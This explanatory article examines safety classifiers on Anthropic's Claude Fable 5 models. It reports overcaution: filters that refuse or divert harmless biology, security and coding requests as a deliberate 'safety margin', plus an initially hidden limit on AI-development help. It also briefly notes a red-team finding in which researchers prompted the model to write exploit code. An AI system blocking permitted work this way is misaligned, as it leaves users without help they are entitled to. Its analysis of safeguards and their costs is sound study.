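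Anthropic's own comparison with its 2025 system is more favourable. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the added computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two refusal figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.38% was an increase over a model without the classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all traffic flagged. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.38% increase as not statistically significant. The fall is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when measured against the separate filters in the table, which are of the same type as the 2025 system.

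### The filters on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners in computer security, and Claude Fable 5, which has more filters, went to the public. Separate classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. If a classifier fired in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

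Filters for different subjects rarely fire on the same request, so their combined false alarm rate is likely to be close to the sum of the individual rates. This rate is an average across all users and varies widely between them. A biologist may trigger fallbacks many times a day, while an accountant may trigger almost none.

Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The reasoning resembles the rule for responding to unreliable alarms. If a harmful answer is a million times as bad as a wrong block, a filter should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of harm. When a blocked request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, the user loses less, so the rule justifies even more false alarms.

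#### Complaints about the launch

Users soon found harmless requests that set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" caused a fallback, although the same question later got a normal answer. In SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that a request to write secure code triggered the filters. False alarms affected basic and defensive work, but people who work close to a forbidden subject see far more of them than the average user.

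Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the classifiers. Hidden guards are hard to correct because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

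The false alarms also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone developing a weapon. Harmful and useful requests can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

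*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, defends this choice. It argues that the realistic alternative to releasing Fable 5 with filters was for users to get the weaker Opus model all of the time, instead of about 5% of the time. The argument is good when applied to users who seldom triggered a filter. Biologists gained little, since most of their questions still went to Opus, but they were no worse off than before. The argument is weaker for long tasks, where switching models halfway through can disrupt work that the stronger model had started.

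#### A new classifier in June

Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic then trained the next filter, a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

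Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports user complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters blocked many software tasks. Anthropic also said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the new classifier did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers, while flagging harmless requests from programmers who had no connection to the incident.

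#### The revisions of August and September

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually reached Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

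The 85% fall in fallbacks does not give a false alarm rate, because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless biology questions or the share of them that caused a fallback. The August announcement applies the figure to all biology fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the announcement is right, and the new classifier misses few of the requests it should block, then at least 85% of the original fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic later decided to allow. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

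Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Interventions fell partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. A rule change like this can reduce interventions without making the filter more accurate.

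Anthropic also tested the filters on coding sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's lighter filters missed some requests about compiled programs that they should have caught. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful requests, so that test cannot show whether the wide safety margin, which causes false alarms, adds protection.

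These documents define "false positive" differently. The system card defines it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block, which excludes harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of the margin. The August announcement counts requests inside the margin as false positives. For a user with a harmless question, either kind of block is a false alarm. Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), still has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology.

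### Task completion with the filters on

Outside evaluators measured the effect of Fable 5's filters while running standard ability tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collects their results from June.

| Evaluator or test | What the filters did |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, an index of ten tests | Fallback on about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | Refusal of 9% of questions |
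| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Refusal or fallback on about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Refusal of nearly 100% |

The filters were the same in each case, so most of the variation comes from the subjects of the tests. A single false alarm rate for Fable 5 would mean little without a description of the requests used to measure it.

Vals AI scored the model twice, once with a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall index score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.2% to 55.6%. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, because Opus 4.8 answered that many correctly. Falling back to Opus 4.8 recovered nearly all of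 the loss on this test, but only because Opus 4.8 is good at such questions.

Diverting tasks to a weaker model recovers less performance when the tasks are beyond that model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the success rate was 17.6% on tasks the filters diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the overall rate would be 21.0% rather than the reported 22.0%, so the article may combine figures from different counts.

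The most direct comparison is between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with stricter and looser filters, respectively. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. If chance did not cause the gap, the stricter filters caused the model to fail about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, even with Opus taking over the blocked ones. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the individual filters. Anthropic could measure those by running the same harmless tasks with each filter alone and then with all of them together, and recording which filters fire on each task.
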